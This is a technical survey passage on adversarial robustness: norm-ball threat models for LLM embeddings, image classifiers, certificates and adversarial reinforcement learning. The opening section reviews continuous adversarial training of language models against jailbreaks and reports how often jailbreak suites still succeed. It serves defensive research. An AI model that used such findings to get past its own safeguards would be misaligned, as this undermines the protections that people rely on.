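A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Tokens are discrete, and adding one changes the length of the sequence, so the difference between two prompts is not a vector with a norm. Rewording a request may also change every token while keeping the meaning. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026) therefore measures changes to token sequences by edit distance, the number of edits needed to turn one sequence into the other.

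Norms can be used again once the model has converted each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Searching for harmful prompts token by token is slow, but gradients make it quick to find harmful changes to embeddings. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) trained models against such changes to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce answers it should refuse. Their training took about 1/299 as much computation as an earlier method that searched for actual text.

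Their limit, ‖δᵢ‖₂ ≤ ε, applies to each token i separately, so it is an energy bound within a token and a peak bound across tokens. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) uses the same limit. *FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019), an older method for improving accuracy on language tasks, instead sets a single L2 limit on the change to the embeddings of the whole sequence. For a prompt of 100 tokens, the per-token limit allows a total L2 norm of up to 10ε, while a sequence limit of ε allows a change of ε to one token or ε/10 to every token. *TAVAT* (2020) combines the two by allowing larger changes to tokens with larger gradients and then limiting the change to the whole sequence.

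Later methods apply the attack in different places. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) perturbs the model's internal activations at several layers, only at the prompt positions, with a separate L2 limit for each layer. *MixAT* (2025) first rewords the harmful request, then searches an L2 ball around the embedding of the reworded request.

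Unlike the units in the ship example, the scale of an embedding ball is not fixed, because the model learns its own embeddings and training could make a fixed ε harmless by lengthening them all. *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (2016) prevented this by normalising the embeddings. Xhonneux and colleagues set ε to 5 to 10 percent of the average length of a token's embedding, depending on the model. Sheshadri and colleagues chose their limits by trying several values, and *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) reports that training with a larger radius made attacks less successful, with little further gain above 1. These radii are training settings and do not describe any attacker.

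A ball that small is unlikely to contain the embedding of any other token, and most points in it correspond to no text at all. Robustness inside the ball therefore protects against actual prompts only if it generalises beyond the ball. Xhonneux and colleagues found that it does generalise to several text attacks, but *MixAT* shows that many harmful requests still succeed. It counts a request as successful if any one of a suite of attacks works. For the model Zephyr-7B, the success rate was 100 percent without a defence, about 70 percent after training by the method of Xhonneux and colleagues, and 15 percent when reworded prompts were added to the training.

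Fu and Wang partly explain why embedding balls help. For a simplified model that solves regression problems, they prove an upper bound on the error under attacks on the original inputs. The bound falls as the embedding radius used in training grows. It also depends on the singular values of the embedding matrix, which determine how much the embedding stretches or shrinks a change to the input. When they added a penalty that keeps these singular values close together, real language models achieved a better balance between resisting jailbreaks and remaining useful.

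## Does robustness within one norm ball carry over to another?

Training against L-infinity attacks does not expose a network to the large changes to single pixels that an L2 ball permits. How well the network withstands them depends on the data. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, L-infinity training gives considerable protection against L2 attacks but little against L1 attacks, which limit the sum of the absolute changes. On handwritten digits, it gives little protection against either.

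### Early failures on handwritten digits

MNIST consists of 28 × 28 greyscale images of digits. Mądry's laboratory challenged others to fool its defended MNIST network with changes of at most 0.3 per pixel. In *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, Sharma and Chen (2017) dropped this limit and searched instead for changes with small L1 and L2 norms. They ran the search on three undefended networks, without using the defended one. At a medium setting of the attack, 94.5 percent of the altered digits fooled the defended network.

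The average change had an L2 norm of 4.2 and an L1 norm of 34, and altered at least one pixel by nearly the full range. A corner of the L-infinity ball has an L2 norm of 8.4 and an L1 norm of 235. The successful attacks were smaller in both norms than changes the network had learned to resist, but more concentrated. Sharma and Chen call the visual distortion minimal, but it is large by the standard of later papers on MNIST, which usually allow an L2 norm of no more than 2.

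Enlarging the ball did not help. When Sharma and Chen repeated the training with a radius of 0.4, accuracy fell to 11.35 percent even on unmodified digits. That is the share of 1s in the test set, so the network probably classified every digit as a 1.

In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) tested the same defended network with fixed limits and many more attacks. They also built ABS, a classifier that learns a separate model of each digit's appearance and picks the digit whose model best fits the image. A second version of ABS first turns every pixel black or white. The table gives the percentage of images that each network still labels correctly after the strongest attack found for each image.

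| Network | No attack | L-infinity, 0.3 | L2, 1.5 | Any change to 12 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 99.1 | 0 | 8 | 19 |
| L-infinity training | 98.8 | 88 | 35 | 0 |
| ABS | 99.0 | 8 | 80 | 78 |
| ABS with black and white pixels | 99.0 | 77 | 39 | 82 |

L-infinity training made the network easier to fool than an undefended one when the attacker could change a few pixels by any amount. Changing four pixels was enough to make it misclassify half the digits, compared with nine for the undefended network. ABS resists these few-pixel attacks better than the L-infinity-trained network but is more vulnerable to L-infinity attacks.

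Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, traced the failure to the network's first layer. Some of its filters output nothing until a pixel exceeds 0.3, and then override the rest of the layer. Most MNIST pixels are black, so an attacker who can add at most 0.3 to each pixel never triggers these filters. An attacker limited to an L2 norm of 2 can push 44 black pixels just past the threshold, or turn four of them white.

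The threshold also makes the weakness harder for gradient-based attacks to find, because the gradient through a filter is zero while the filter is off, an effect called gradient masking. At an L2 radius of 2, the network kept 78.1 percent accuracy under a gradient attack but only 14.0 percent under the Boundary Attack, which uses only the network's predicted labels.

### The same test on photographs

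Croce and Hein (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single ℓp-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, one against each norm. The radii were 8/255 for L-infinity, 0.5 for L2 and 12 for L1. The last column gives the accuracy against the union of the balls, where the attacker may choose the most harmful of the three for each image.

| Trained against | No attack | L-infinity | L2 | L1 | Union |
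|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 84.0 | 48.1 | 59.7 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| L2 | 88.9 | 27.3 | 68.7 | 25.3 | 20.9 |
| L1 | 85.9 | 22.1 | 64.9 | 59.5 | 22.1 |

On L2 attacks, the accuracy of a network trained against L-infinity attacks is within nine percentage points of that of an L2-trained network, but on L-infinity attacks the L2-trained network is 21 points less accurate than the L-infinity-trained one.

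A linear classifier with weights c suggests why L-infinity training helps much more against L2 changes than against L1 changes. If the classifier withstands every change of up to 8/255 per value, it also withstands L2 changes up to (8/255) · ‖c‖₁/‖c‖₂, which reaches 0.5 if the weights are spread evenly over at least 254 values. To withstand an L1 change of 12, the classifier must have no single weight larger in magnitude than 1/383 of ‖c‖₁. A few unusually large weights can violate this L1 condition while barely reducing the L2 bound. Deep networks are not linear, so this is only a plausible explanation.

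The pattern also appears in larger networks. A much bigger CIFAR-10 network, among the best under L-infinity attacks, kept 65.6 percent accuracy against them and 66.9 percent against L2 attacks, but only 8.1 percent against L1 attacks. On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, an L-infinity-trained ResNet-50 kept 29.8 percent accuracy against L-infinity changes of up to 4/255, 17.7 percent against L2 changes of up to 2, and 0 percent against L1 changes of up to 255.

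### A case in which two kinds of robustness exclude each other

Tramèr and Boneh asked whether such gaps come from poor training or are unavoidable for any classifier. They proved that a conflict is unavoidable in a simple artificial task. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature, x₀, equals y with high probability, say 0.95, and −y otherwise. Each of d weak features equals ηy plus normal noise with standard deviation 1, where η is small.

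With η = 0.04, a single weak feature is nearly useless, but the sum of all 10,000 has a mean of 400y and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign almost always matches the sign of y. The table compares a classifier that uses only x₀ with one that uses only the sum.

| Classifier | No attack | L-infinity, 0.08 | L1, 2 | L2, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of x₀ | 95 | 95 | 0 | 0 |
| Sign of the sum | over 99.9 | under 0.1 | over 99.9 | 97.7 |

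The L-infinity attacker can shift every weak feature by 0.08, which moves the sum from 400 to −400, but can hardly change x₀. The L1 attacker can flip x₀ but can move the sum by only 2.

Using both the strong and weak features does not help, because no classifier can average more than 50 percent accuracy across the L-infinity and L1 attacks. When the L-infinity attacker shifts the weak features of an example labeled +1, the strong feature still looks like +1 but the weak ones look like −1. The L1 attacker produces the same pattern by flipping x₀, the strong feature, in an example labeled −1. The two attacked examples have the same distribution but different correct labels, so any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other, and a classifier's accuracies under these two attacks add up to 1.

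Tramèr and Boneh state the result for L-infinity and L1. Their argument also applies to L-infinity and L2, the peak and energy balls compared here, because flipping x₀ changes the input by 2 in L2 norm. The last column shows that a classifier can be quite robust within that L2 ball if it sacrifices robustness within the L-infinity ball.

Tramèr and Boneh caution that distributions this simple may not be evidence about real data. A photograph may contain features that are robust in both senses. The theorem shows only that some data have no such features, and we need experiments to find out how much of the conflict remains in practice.

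### The measured cost

Tramèr and Boneh extended adversarial training to several norm balls with two methods, both of which attack each training image under every norm. The "max" method then trains on the most harmful of the resulting images, while the "avg" method trains on all of them. Their MNIST experiments used an L-infinity radius of 0.3, an L2 radius of 2 and an L1 radius of 10.

| Trained against | L-infinity | L2 | L1 | Union |
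|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 91.1 | 11.3 | 12.1 | 6.8 |
| L2 | 0.4 | 71.8 | 68.0 | 0.4 |
| L1 | 0.0 | 50.6 | 78.5 | 0.0 |
| All, "avg" | 76.7 | 58.3 | 53.9 | 49.9 |
| All, "max" | 71.7 | 56.0 | 62.6 | 52.4 |

A network that matched all three specialists could reach up to 71.8 percent accuracy against the union. The best result is 19 points lower. Training failure explains part of this gap, because the networks trained on all three norms also learned thresholds that mask gradients.

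The loss of accuracy was smaller on CIFAR-10. With an L-infinity radius of 4/255 and an L1 radius of 2000/255, "max" training reached 61.1 percent accuracy against the union of the two attacks, compared with an upper limit of 66.2 percent. These networks labelled every training picture correctly under attack, so they had enough capacity to resist both attacks on those pictures, but their robustness did not fully carry over to new ones.

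### Better ways to train against several balls

"Max" training runs a separate attack for each norm, and the attacks share no information. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (Maini, Wong and Kolter, 2019) merges them into one attack, multi steepest descent. At each step, this attack computes the gradient once and tries three moves from the current image. The L-infinity move uses the signs of the gradient, the L2 move follows the gradient, and the L1 move changes only the values with the largest gradients. The attack brings each result back into its own norm ball, keeps the one with the highest loss and continues from there.

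On MNIST, with the radii above, multi steepest descent reached 58.4 percent accuracy against the union, compared with 42.1 percent for Maini and colleagues' own version of "max". On CIFAR-10 they reported 47.0 percent, compared with 40.6 for "avg" and 34.9 for "max". The CIFAR-10 advantage over "max" disappeared when Croce and Hein trained both methods with their own settings and stronger L1 attacks, with "max" reaching 44.0 percent and multi steepest descent 43.9. Multi steepest descent still takes less computation than "max" and, at least on MNIST, depends less on careful tuning.

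Croce and Hein train on only the two extreme norms, L1 and L-infinity, and get L2 robustness as a by-product. For a linear classifier this follows from a short calculation. Let m be the margin, the amount by which the score would have to change to alter the label. Resisting both balls requires

(8/255) · ‖c‖₁ ≤ m and 12 · ‖c‖∞ ≤ m.

Since ‖c‖₂² is at most ‖c‖₁ · ‖c‖∞, the classifier also resists every L2 change up to √(12 × 8/255), or 0.61, which is more than the usual radius of 0.5. The two balls contain every L2 change only up to about 0.22. The rest of the protection comes from linearity, because a linear classifier that is right at two points is also right everywhere between them.

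The argument is only a conjecture for deep networks, but Croce and Hein tested it. They varied the two radii while keeping their product constant, so the formula always predicted the same L2 robustness. The measured L2 robustness hardly changed, although the radius of the L2 ball that fits inside the other two ranged from 0.13 to 0.44.

Their method attacks each batch of images with only one of the two norms, more often choosing the one with the higher recent error. An epoch, one pass through the training images, took 160 seconds, compared with 306 for multi steepest descent and 466 for "max". The method can also briefly fine-tune an existing network. Three epochs raised the large network's accuracy from 8.1 to 58.3 percent against L1 attacks and to 51.2 percent against the union, but lowered its L-infinity accuracy from 65.6 to 54.3 percent. One epoch on ImageNet raised the ResNet-50's accuracy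 against the union from zero to 21.7 percent.

In *RAMP*, Jiang and Singh (2024) tried to reduce this loss of L-infinity robustness. During fine-tuning, they attacked each picture under both norms. If the network still labelled the L-infinity version correctly, a penalty pulled its prediction for the L1 version towards its prediction for the L-infinity one. When training from scratch, they also mixed in updates from ordinary training in the layers where these pointed in a similar direction to the adversarial updates.

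The table gives results for a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 with the same radii as before.

| Method | No attack | L-infinity | L2 | L1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Avg" | 84.6 | 40.8 | 68.4 | 52.1 | 40.1 |
| "Max" | 80.4 | 45.7 | 66.0 | 48.6 | 44.0 |
| Multi steepest descent | 81.1 | 44.9 | 65.9 | 49.5 | 43.9 |
| L1 and L-infinity only | 82.2 | 42.7 | 67.5 | 53.6 | 42.4 |
| RAMP | 81.2 | 46.0 | 65.8 | 48.3 | 44.6 |

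RAMP's lead over "max" is no larger than the variation between training runs. Its gains are clearer when it is used to fine-tune larger networks. On ImageNet it reached 29.1 percent accuracy against the union, compared with 23.4 percent for Croce and Hein's method, but lost 2.4 points on unmodified pictures. Its best CIFAR-10 result was 53.3 percent.

For comparison, the 2024 study of scaling laws described in the previous section reached 73.71 percent on CIFAR-10 for the L-infinity ball alone. The networks differ, so the 20-point gap does not isolate the effect of covering all three balls. RobustBench ranks L-infinity and L2 defences separately, and a high place in either ranking is not evidence of robustness to L1 attacks.

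Accuracy against the union also depends heavily on the radii. When Jiang and Singh reduced the L-infinity radius to 2/255, RAMP's union accuracy rose to 59.1 percent, the same as its accuracy against L1 attacks alone. When they raised the L2 radius to 1.5, it fell to 37.1 percent, almost the same as its L2 accuracy. At that larger L2 radius, the method that trains only on L1 and L-infinity fell to 25.5 percent, as expected, because the argument for it covers L2 changes only up to about 0.61. In each case, accuracy against one ball almost entirely determined accuracy against the union, so the choice of radii largely determines which kind of robustness the score measures.

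### Attacks that were absent from training

Croce and Hein also tested larger CIFAR-10 networks against eight attacks that the networks had not been trained on. One attack changed a few pixels, one changed a patch and one changed the frame of the picture. The other five optimised fog, snow, striped noise, elastic distortion and JPEG compression. The last column of the table shows accuracy under random, non-adversarial corruptions such as blur and noise.

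| Training | Average over the eight attacks | Worst of the eight for each picture | Random corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 12.2 | 0.0 | 71.6 |
| L-infinity | 30.5 | 2.0 | 72.6 |
| L2 | 29.6 | 4.5 | 79.2 |
| L1 | 34.9 | 8.6 | 75.0 |
| All three, "max" | 39.7 | 15.3 | 71.3 |
| L1 and L-infinity only | 40.4 | 15.9 | 71.3 |

Training against several norm balls also helps against attacks outside them, although even the best network fails on 84 percent of pictures if the attacker can choose among the eight attacks. It does not help with random corruptions, where L2 training does best. Under optimised fog, every network trained against norm balls did worse than the ordinary network.

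The single norm ball that transfers best depends on which attacks are tested. Jiang and Singh's test omitted the patches and frames. Against the worst of its six attacks, the L-infinity network had the highest accuracy of the single-norm networks, at 19.1 percent, and the L1 network had the lowest, at 12.8 percent. RAMP reached 26.1 percent.

*Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) measures how further training an L-infinity-robust CIFAR-10 network against one of 21 attacks changes its robustness to the others. Some of these attacks are "semantic", meaning that they alter properties such as colour or orientation. Training on norm balls improved robustness to most semantic attacks, but training on most semantic attacks tended to reduce robustness within norm balls. Overall, the effects added up to a small net loss. The starting point probably contributes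 to that result, since an already robust network has more robustness to lose than an undefended one.

Training a network to be robust in one norm can still make robustness in another much easier to learn. Croce and Hein fine-tuned the large L-infinity network for three epochs against L1 attacks alone. Its accuracy against those attacks reached 70.2 percent, ten points above the previous best for any network, although it was larger than that network and used extra data. Its L-infinity accuracy dropped to 33.9 percent. So the network can reuse its features for the new ball, but it loses much of its robustness in the old one unless the training is designed to keep both.

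### Certificates from random noise

All these accuracies come from attacks, and a stronger attack could lower them. A certificate instead proves that no change within a ball alters the label. Randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter analysed in 2019, can provide one for almost any classifier. It makes many copies of a picture, adds independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to every value, and returns the label that wins most often. If the winning label has a probability p above one half, the answer cannot change within an L2 radius of

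R = σ Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.58.

The proof uses the underlying classifier whose vote falls fastest as the picture moves. This worst-case classifier has a flat decision boundary perpendicular to the movement. If its vote is p, the picture lies σΦ⁻¹(p) from the boundary, so even in the worst case the vote cannot drop to one half before the picture has moved that far. The program estimates p from a sample of noisy copies, so the certificate holds with high confidence, not certainty. Cohen and colleagues certified 49 percent of ImageNet test pictures at an L2 radius of 0.5.

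An L2 certificate of radius r also covers an L-infinity ball of radius r/√d, where d is the number of values in the picture. For a CIFAR-10 picture, the radius of 0.58 covers L-infinity changes of up to 2.7/255. For a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, it covers only 0.38/255, less than one step of brightness. To certify 8/255 with p = 0.99, the noise would need a standard deviation of 0.75 times the full range from black to white on CIFAR-10 and 5.2 times that range on the photograph, which would obscure almost all of the photograph.

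Changing the type of noise cannot remove this barrier. Suppose an attacker adds ε to each of the d values. Their sum moves by dε, while independent noise with standard deviation σ in each value gives the sum a standard deviation of σ√d. Once ε is much larger than σ/√d, a classifier that uses the sum can distinguish the original picture from the attacked one despite the noise, and can vote differently on them. A certificate that uses only the vote must account for such a classifier.

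Three papers from 2020 made versions of this argument precise. Blum and colleagues proved that the typical size of noise that protects every underlying classifier against L-infinity changes of size ε must grow in proportion to ε√d for nearly all pixels. Kumar and colleagues showed that, for independent noise of fixed size, the largest certifiable L-infinity radius shrinks as 1/√d. Yang and colleagues proved a similar limit for any method that uses only label frequencies.

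The factor is the same √T that separated the energy and peak balls over T time steps. The barrier limits only what this kind of certificate can prove, so a smoothed network may resist much larger L-infinity changes than its certificate covers.

### Networks with a limited gain

Another kind of certificate relies on designing the network to have limited gain. A network is 1-Lipschitz in a norm if its outputs are never further apart than its inputs, measured in that norm. To change the predicted class, an attacker then has to change the input enough to close the gap between the two highest scores.

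For L2, designers can use layers whose matrices preserve energy, like the all-pass systems in the section on worst disturbances. Setting negative values to zero would discard part of the signal, so Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2019) instead sort the values within small groups, which also preserves energy. If the top two scores differ by m, no disturbance with an L2 norm below m/√2 can change the label.

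The same approach works less well for L-infinity. The peak gain of a layer is the largest sum of absolute weights into any one neuron, so limiting the gain to 1 means that no neuron's absolute weights can add up to more than 1. If a neuron weights 3,072 values equally, each weight can be at most 1/3,072, compared with about 1/55 under an energy limit. Useful signals spread thinly across the picture therefore become very weak.

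Zhang and colleagues (2021) replaced the weighted sum in each neuron with a distance. The neuron stores a reference vector and outputs the largest absolute difference between its entries and the input's, plus a constant. If no input value changes by more than ε, no output does either. When the highest output exceeds the next highest by m, the label therefore cannot change within an L-infinity radius of m/2. They certified 93.09 percent of MNIST digits at a radius of 0.3 and 35.42 percent of CIFAR-10 pictures at 8/255. The CIFAR-10 figure is less than half of the 73.71 percent accuracy that the best network kept under attack at the same radius, but no future attack within that radius can lower the certified figure.

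### What a claim about one ball covers

A robustness certificate for one norm ball extends to a ball of another norm only up to the largest radius at which the second ball fits inside the first. The largest balls that fit for CIFAR-10 images are listed below.

| Certified ball | L-infinity | L2 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, 8/255 | 8/255 | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| L2, 0.5 | 2.3/255 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
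| L1, 12 | 1.0/255 | 0.22 | 12 |

An L-infinity certificate at 8/255 therefore guarantees almost nothing against L2 attacks at the usual radius of 0.5, which is 16 times the L2 radius it covers. The ResNet-18 trained on the L-infinity ball still classified 59.7 percent of images correctly under L2 attacks of that size, so measured robustness can extend far beyond the guaranteed radius. The same network's accuracy was only 6.3 percent under L1 attacks, so robustness to another norm shouldn't be assumed without a test. Reporting only an L-infinity result is not misleading about that ball, but a buyer who expects attackers to choose their own method needs the accuracy against the union of the balls, with all the radii stated.

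Even that figure is for an attacker who uses one kind of change per picture. Tramèr and Boneh let the attacker split the budget between two kinds. Mixing changes from two norm balls gives the attacker no advantage against a linear classifier, and on CIFAR-10 mixing L-infinity and L1 changes lowered accuracy only from 61.1 to 58.0 percent. Combining L-infinity changes with small rotations and shifts lowered accuracy more, from 65.7 to 56.0 percent on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8 to 62.6 percent on MNIST, although both networks had trained against each kind of change separately.

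## How should an adversary's budget be spread in reinforcement learning?

In reinforcement learning, a program (the agent) learns to act by trial and error. An attacker who interferes with an agent, such as a ship's autopilot, can do so at every step of the voyage, whereas one who alters a picture acts only once. The threat model therefore also has to specify how the interference may add up over time, which brings back the choice between a total limit and a limit at each moment.

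A Markov decision process models a task that moves from state to state in discrete steps. At each step the agent chooses an action, and the state and action determine the probabilities of the next state and the reward. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It may involve chance, and it may depend on only the current state or on the full history. An episode is one run of the task, from a starting state to an end such as a goal, a fall or a time limit. Its return is the sum of the rewards, often with later rewards discounted.

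An adversary might push the ship's hull, falsify the compass reading or alter the rudder command. In the table, δₜ is the perturbation at step t, whichever of these it affects, and T is the number of steps.

| Limit | Constraint | Admits | Excludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price on energy | none, but the adversary pays λ‖δₜ‖² at each step | any perturbation that does enough harm to pay for itself | nothing outright |
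| Per-step budget | ‖δₜ‖ ≤ ε at every step | full-size perturbations at every step, in any directions | a single perturbation larger than ε |
| Episode budget | √(‖δ₁‖² + … + ‖δ_T‖²) ≤ B | one perturbation of size B, or B/√T at every step | more than B/√T at every step |
| Count | δₜ ≠ 0 at no more than N steps | N perturbations at moments the adversary picks | steady interference |
| Change between steps | ‖δₜ − δₜ₋₁‖ ≤ ε̄ and ‖δₜ‖ ≤ ε | a lasting bias or slow drift | rapid reversals |

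The per-step budget corresponds to the peak bound in control, and the episode budget to the energy bound.

### A price on energy

Morimoto and Doya (2005) brought the quadratic-penalty game of H-infinity control into reinforcement learning, with a second learner as the opponent. Near the upright position of an inverted pendulum, where the dynamics are almost linear, the learned policy matched the one from H-infinity theory. When the pendulum had to swing up from below, their policy still worked after changes in weight and friction that made an ordinary reinforcement learner fail.

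Training against such an adversary can fail even for linear systems with quadratic costs, as Zhang, Hu and Başar showed in 2020. For the boat from the section on optimal controllers, the game has a solution, a correction of −0.82x, when the adversary's penalty is 3 per unit of energy. But if training starts from the linear-quadratic regulator, −0.62x, a long, steady push causes almost 3.62 units of cost per unit of energy. The adversary then gains about 0.62 per unit of energy after the penalty, so its total gain has no limit and there is no worst disturbance for the agent to train against. Zhang and colleagues proved that a version with nested training loops converges if the first policy is already robustly stable.

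*Taming the Adversary* (2026) describes a similar difficulty in deep reinforcement learning, where the policy is a neural network. The adversary can learn faster than the agent, which leads to overly aggressive disturbances and unstable training. The paper keeps the agent's reward unchanged and regulates the adversary through a ratio of cost to disturbance, the same kind of ratio as the squared energy gain. Under such an objective, a larger disturbance helps the adversary only if it raises the cost by a larger proportion.

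### A separate limit at every step

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto et al., 2017) treats errors in a simulator as extra forces on the robot. A second learner is trained to choose forces that minimize the robot's return. Because this adversary is a trained policy, it can time its pushes, for example to when a hopping robot's foot is in the air. *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2022) also lets such an adversary alter gravity and friction.

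When the same limit applies to observations, the adversary shows the agent a false state s̃ₜ with ‖s̃ₜ − sₜ‖ ≤ ε but leaves the true state unchanged. Every observation then has a norm ball around it like the one in the previous two sections. If no point in any of these balls changes the policy's action, the attack cannot affect the return. Earlier certificates relied on this condition, so they fail if the adversary can change the action at even one step of a long episode.

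A per-step budget keeps the adversary's problem simple. If the policy uses only the current observation, the worst return V from state s satisfies

V(s) = the minimum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of the expected value of r + V(s′),

where r is the reward and s′ the next state. The adversary needs no memory. It needs none under a price on energy either, because a unit of energy costs the same however much it has already used.

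### One budget for the whole episode

Under an episode budget, the adversary's options at each step depend on what it has already spent. Suppose that an episode contains two critical observations, and that a perturbation of size 0.8 to either makes the agent take a disastrous action. With a budget of 1, the adversary can attack only one of them, because afterwards it has √(1 − 0.64) = 0.6 left. The second observation is therefore vulnerable only if the adversary spared the first. The recursion has to carry the remaining budget b along with the state:

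V(s, b) = the minimum over ‖δ‖ ≤ b of the expected value of r + V(s′, √(b² − ‖δ‖²)).

An agent with falsified observations usually can't work out how much of the budget the adversary has used, whereas the crew of the ship in the channel could infer each push from the ship's movement.

Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, found a guarantee that doesn't require the agent to know. They adapted randomised smoothing to episodes by adding independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to every observation before the policy sees it. If the smoothed agent reaches a given return with probability p when nobody attacks, then under any attack with episode budget B it still reaches that return with probability at least

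Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. For an agent that wins 99 percent of its games, the guarantee is 91 percent at B = σ, 63 percent at B = 2σ and 25 percent at B = 3σ.

The proof for images fails here because the adversary adapts. It sees how the agent reacted to the noise at one step before it chooses the next perturbation, so the observations together no longer follow a normal distribution with a shifted centre. Kumar and colleagues instead work backwards from the end of the episode. Normal noise has the same spread in every direction, so in the worst case only the norm of a perturbation matters. They can therefore merge the last two perturbations into one with the same total norm without changing the worst-case probability. Repeating this puts the whole budget in a single coordinate of the first observation, which reduces the problem to the static one.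 They also construct a one-step game that attains the bound, so the bound cannot be improved without further assumptions about the task.

They tested the method on balancing a pole on a cart (Cartpole), driving an underpowered car up a hill (Mountain Car), and the Atari games Pong and Freeway. Each certificate used 10,000 episodes and holds with 95 percent confidence. To test undefended agents, they built an attacker that saves its budget. It perturbs an observation only if the agent's value estimate for its best action exceeds its estimate for the action the attacker wants it to take by a set threshold, and it stops enlarging the perturbation as soon as the agent switches. In Cartpole and in Pong played to a single goal, undefended agents scored less under this attack than the average score guaranteed for smoothed agents under any attack with the same budget.

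An episode certificate also implies a per-step one, but a weak one.

| Task | Steps in an episode | Per-step budget covered by an episode budget of B |
|---|---|---|
| Pong, one goal | about 100 | B/10 |
| Cartpole | up to 200 | B/14 |
| Freeway | 250 | B/16 |
| Mountain Car | up to 999 | B/32 |

The method failed on a full game of Pong, which lasts until one side has 21 goals. The bound allows for a worst-case task in which one early perturbation ruins everything that follows, but in Pong each round depends little on earlier ones. To spoil the same share of rounds in a longer game, an attacker needs a budget that grows with the square root of the number of rounds. The noise the agent can tolerate does not grow with the game's length, so the certificate becomes useless. Energy bounds in control have the same weakness over long voyages.

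The smoothed agents did much better under attack than their certificates guaranteed. Kumar and colleagues say this may be partly because their attack on smoothed agents was weak. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) extends the approach from episode budgets in the energy norm to budgets in other ℓp norms.

### A limit on the number of attacked steps

Some moments in an episode matter much more than others. In Pong, the agent's choice is critical when the ball nears its paddle and almost irrelevant when the ball is moving away. *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin et al., 2017) compared an attacker that perturbs every observation with one that chooses when to attack. In five Atari games, the selective attacker reduced the agents' rewards just as much while attacking a quarter as often. If the perturbations are the same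 size, attacking a quarter as often halves the attack's energy norm.

They attacked less often to avoid detection, which neither an energy norm nor a per-step norm measures. Limiting the number of attacks doesn't limit the size of each perturbation, so a per-step limit is needed as well. The adversary again has to keep track of its past, but it only needs to store the number of attacks it has left.

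The second attack in the same paper uses a planned series of perturbations to lure the agent to a state the attacker has chosen, and it succeeded more than 70 percent of the time. A defence that checks each observation separately would miss the plan.

### A limit on the change between steps

A per-step budget lets the wind blow at full strength in one direction at one step and in the opposite direction at the next. In *Game-Theoretic Robust Reinforcement Learning Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023) argue that training against wind that can reverse this quickly makes a policy too cautious. They keep the per-step budget ε and add a limit ε̄ on the change from one step to the next, like the rate limits in control. In most of their experiments ε̄ is a fifth of ε, so an adversary at full strength needs ten steps to reach full strength in the opposite direction.

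They tested both kinds of attack on five simulated robots, from a one-legged hopper to a humanoid, using the values of ε from earlier work. Their method, GRAD, keeps a collection of agents and a collection of adversaries. In each round it trains a new agent against a mixture of the existing adversaries, then a new adversary against a mixture of the agents. The rival methods include PA-ATLA-PPO, which alternates between training an agent and training one strong per-step attacker, and WocaR-PPO, which trains the agent on an estimate of its worst-case return under a per-step budget.

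GRAD's average return under coupled attacks on observations was 45 percent higher than the strongest rival's. On the humanoid with perturbed actions, it led by 17 percent under per-step attacks and by 40 percent under coupled ones. The table gives average returns for a variant in which the adversary's perturbation must stay close to the mean of the last ten perturbations.

| Training method | Hopper | Walker | HalfCheetah | Ant | Humanoid |
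|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PA-ATLA-PPO | 2,334 | 2,137 | 3,669 | 2,689 | 1,573 |
| WocaR-PPO | 2,256 | 2,619 | 4,228 | 3,229 | 2,017 |
| GRAD | 2,869 | 3,134 | 4,439 | 3,617 | 2,736 |

GRAD's lead over the better rival ranges from 5 percent on HalfCheetah, which is less than one standard deviation, to 36 percent on the humanoid. Part of this lead may come from longer training, because GRAD trained for 10 to 20 million steps and the PA-ATLA agents trained for only 2 to 10 million.

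Coupled attacks obey a limit on change as well as the per-step budget, so their exact worst case can't be worse than the exact worst case under the per-step budget alone. Yet WocaR-PPO did badly against attackers with ε̄ = 0.02 and better as Liang and colleagues loosened the limit. The attackers are trained by reinforcement learning, and they evidently fail to find the worst perturbation in the larger set. A limit on change narrows their search to lasting pushes in one direction, which are hard for a walking robot to withstand. So when a policy trained against per-step attacks fails against coupled ones, the reason is that its training never found those attacks, even though the per-step budget allowed them.

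A limit on how much the disturbance can change lowers the true worst case only for some systems. The worst disturbance in the earlier 0.9 example is a constant push, which satisfies any such limit, but a strict enough limit would rule out the square wave that is worst for the rolling ship.

### Errors in the transition probabilities

So far the adversary has interfered with a known task, but an agent's model of the task may also be wrong, usually because the transition probabilities are estimates from limited data. A robust Markov decision process replaces the single model with a set of models, and the best policy is the one with the highest worst-case return over that set.

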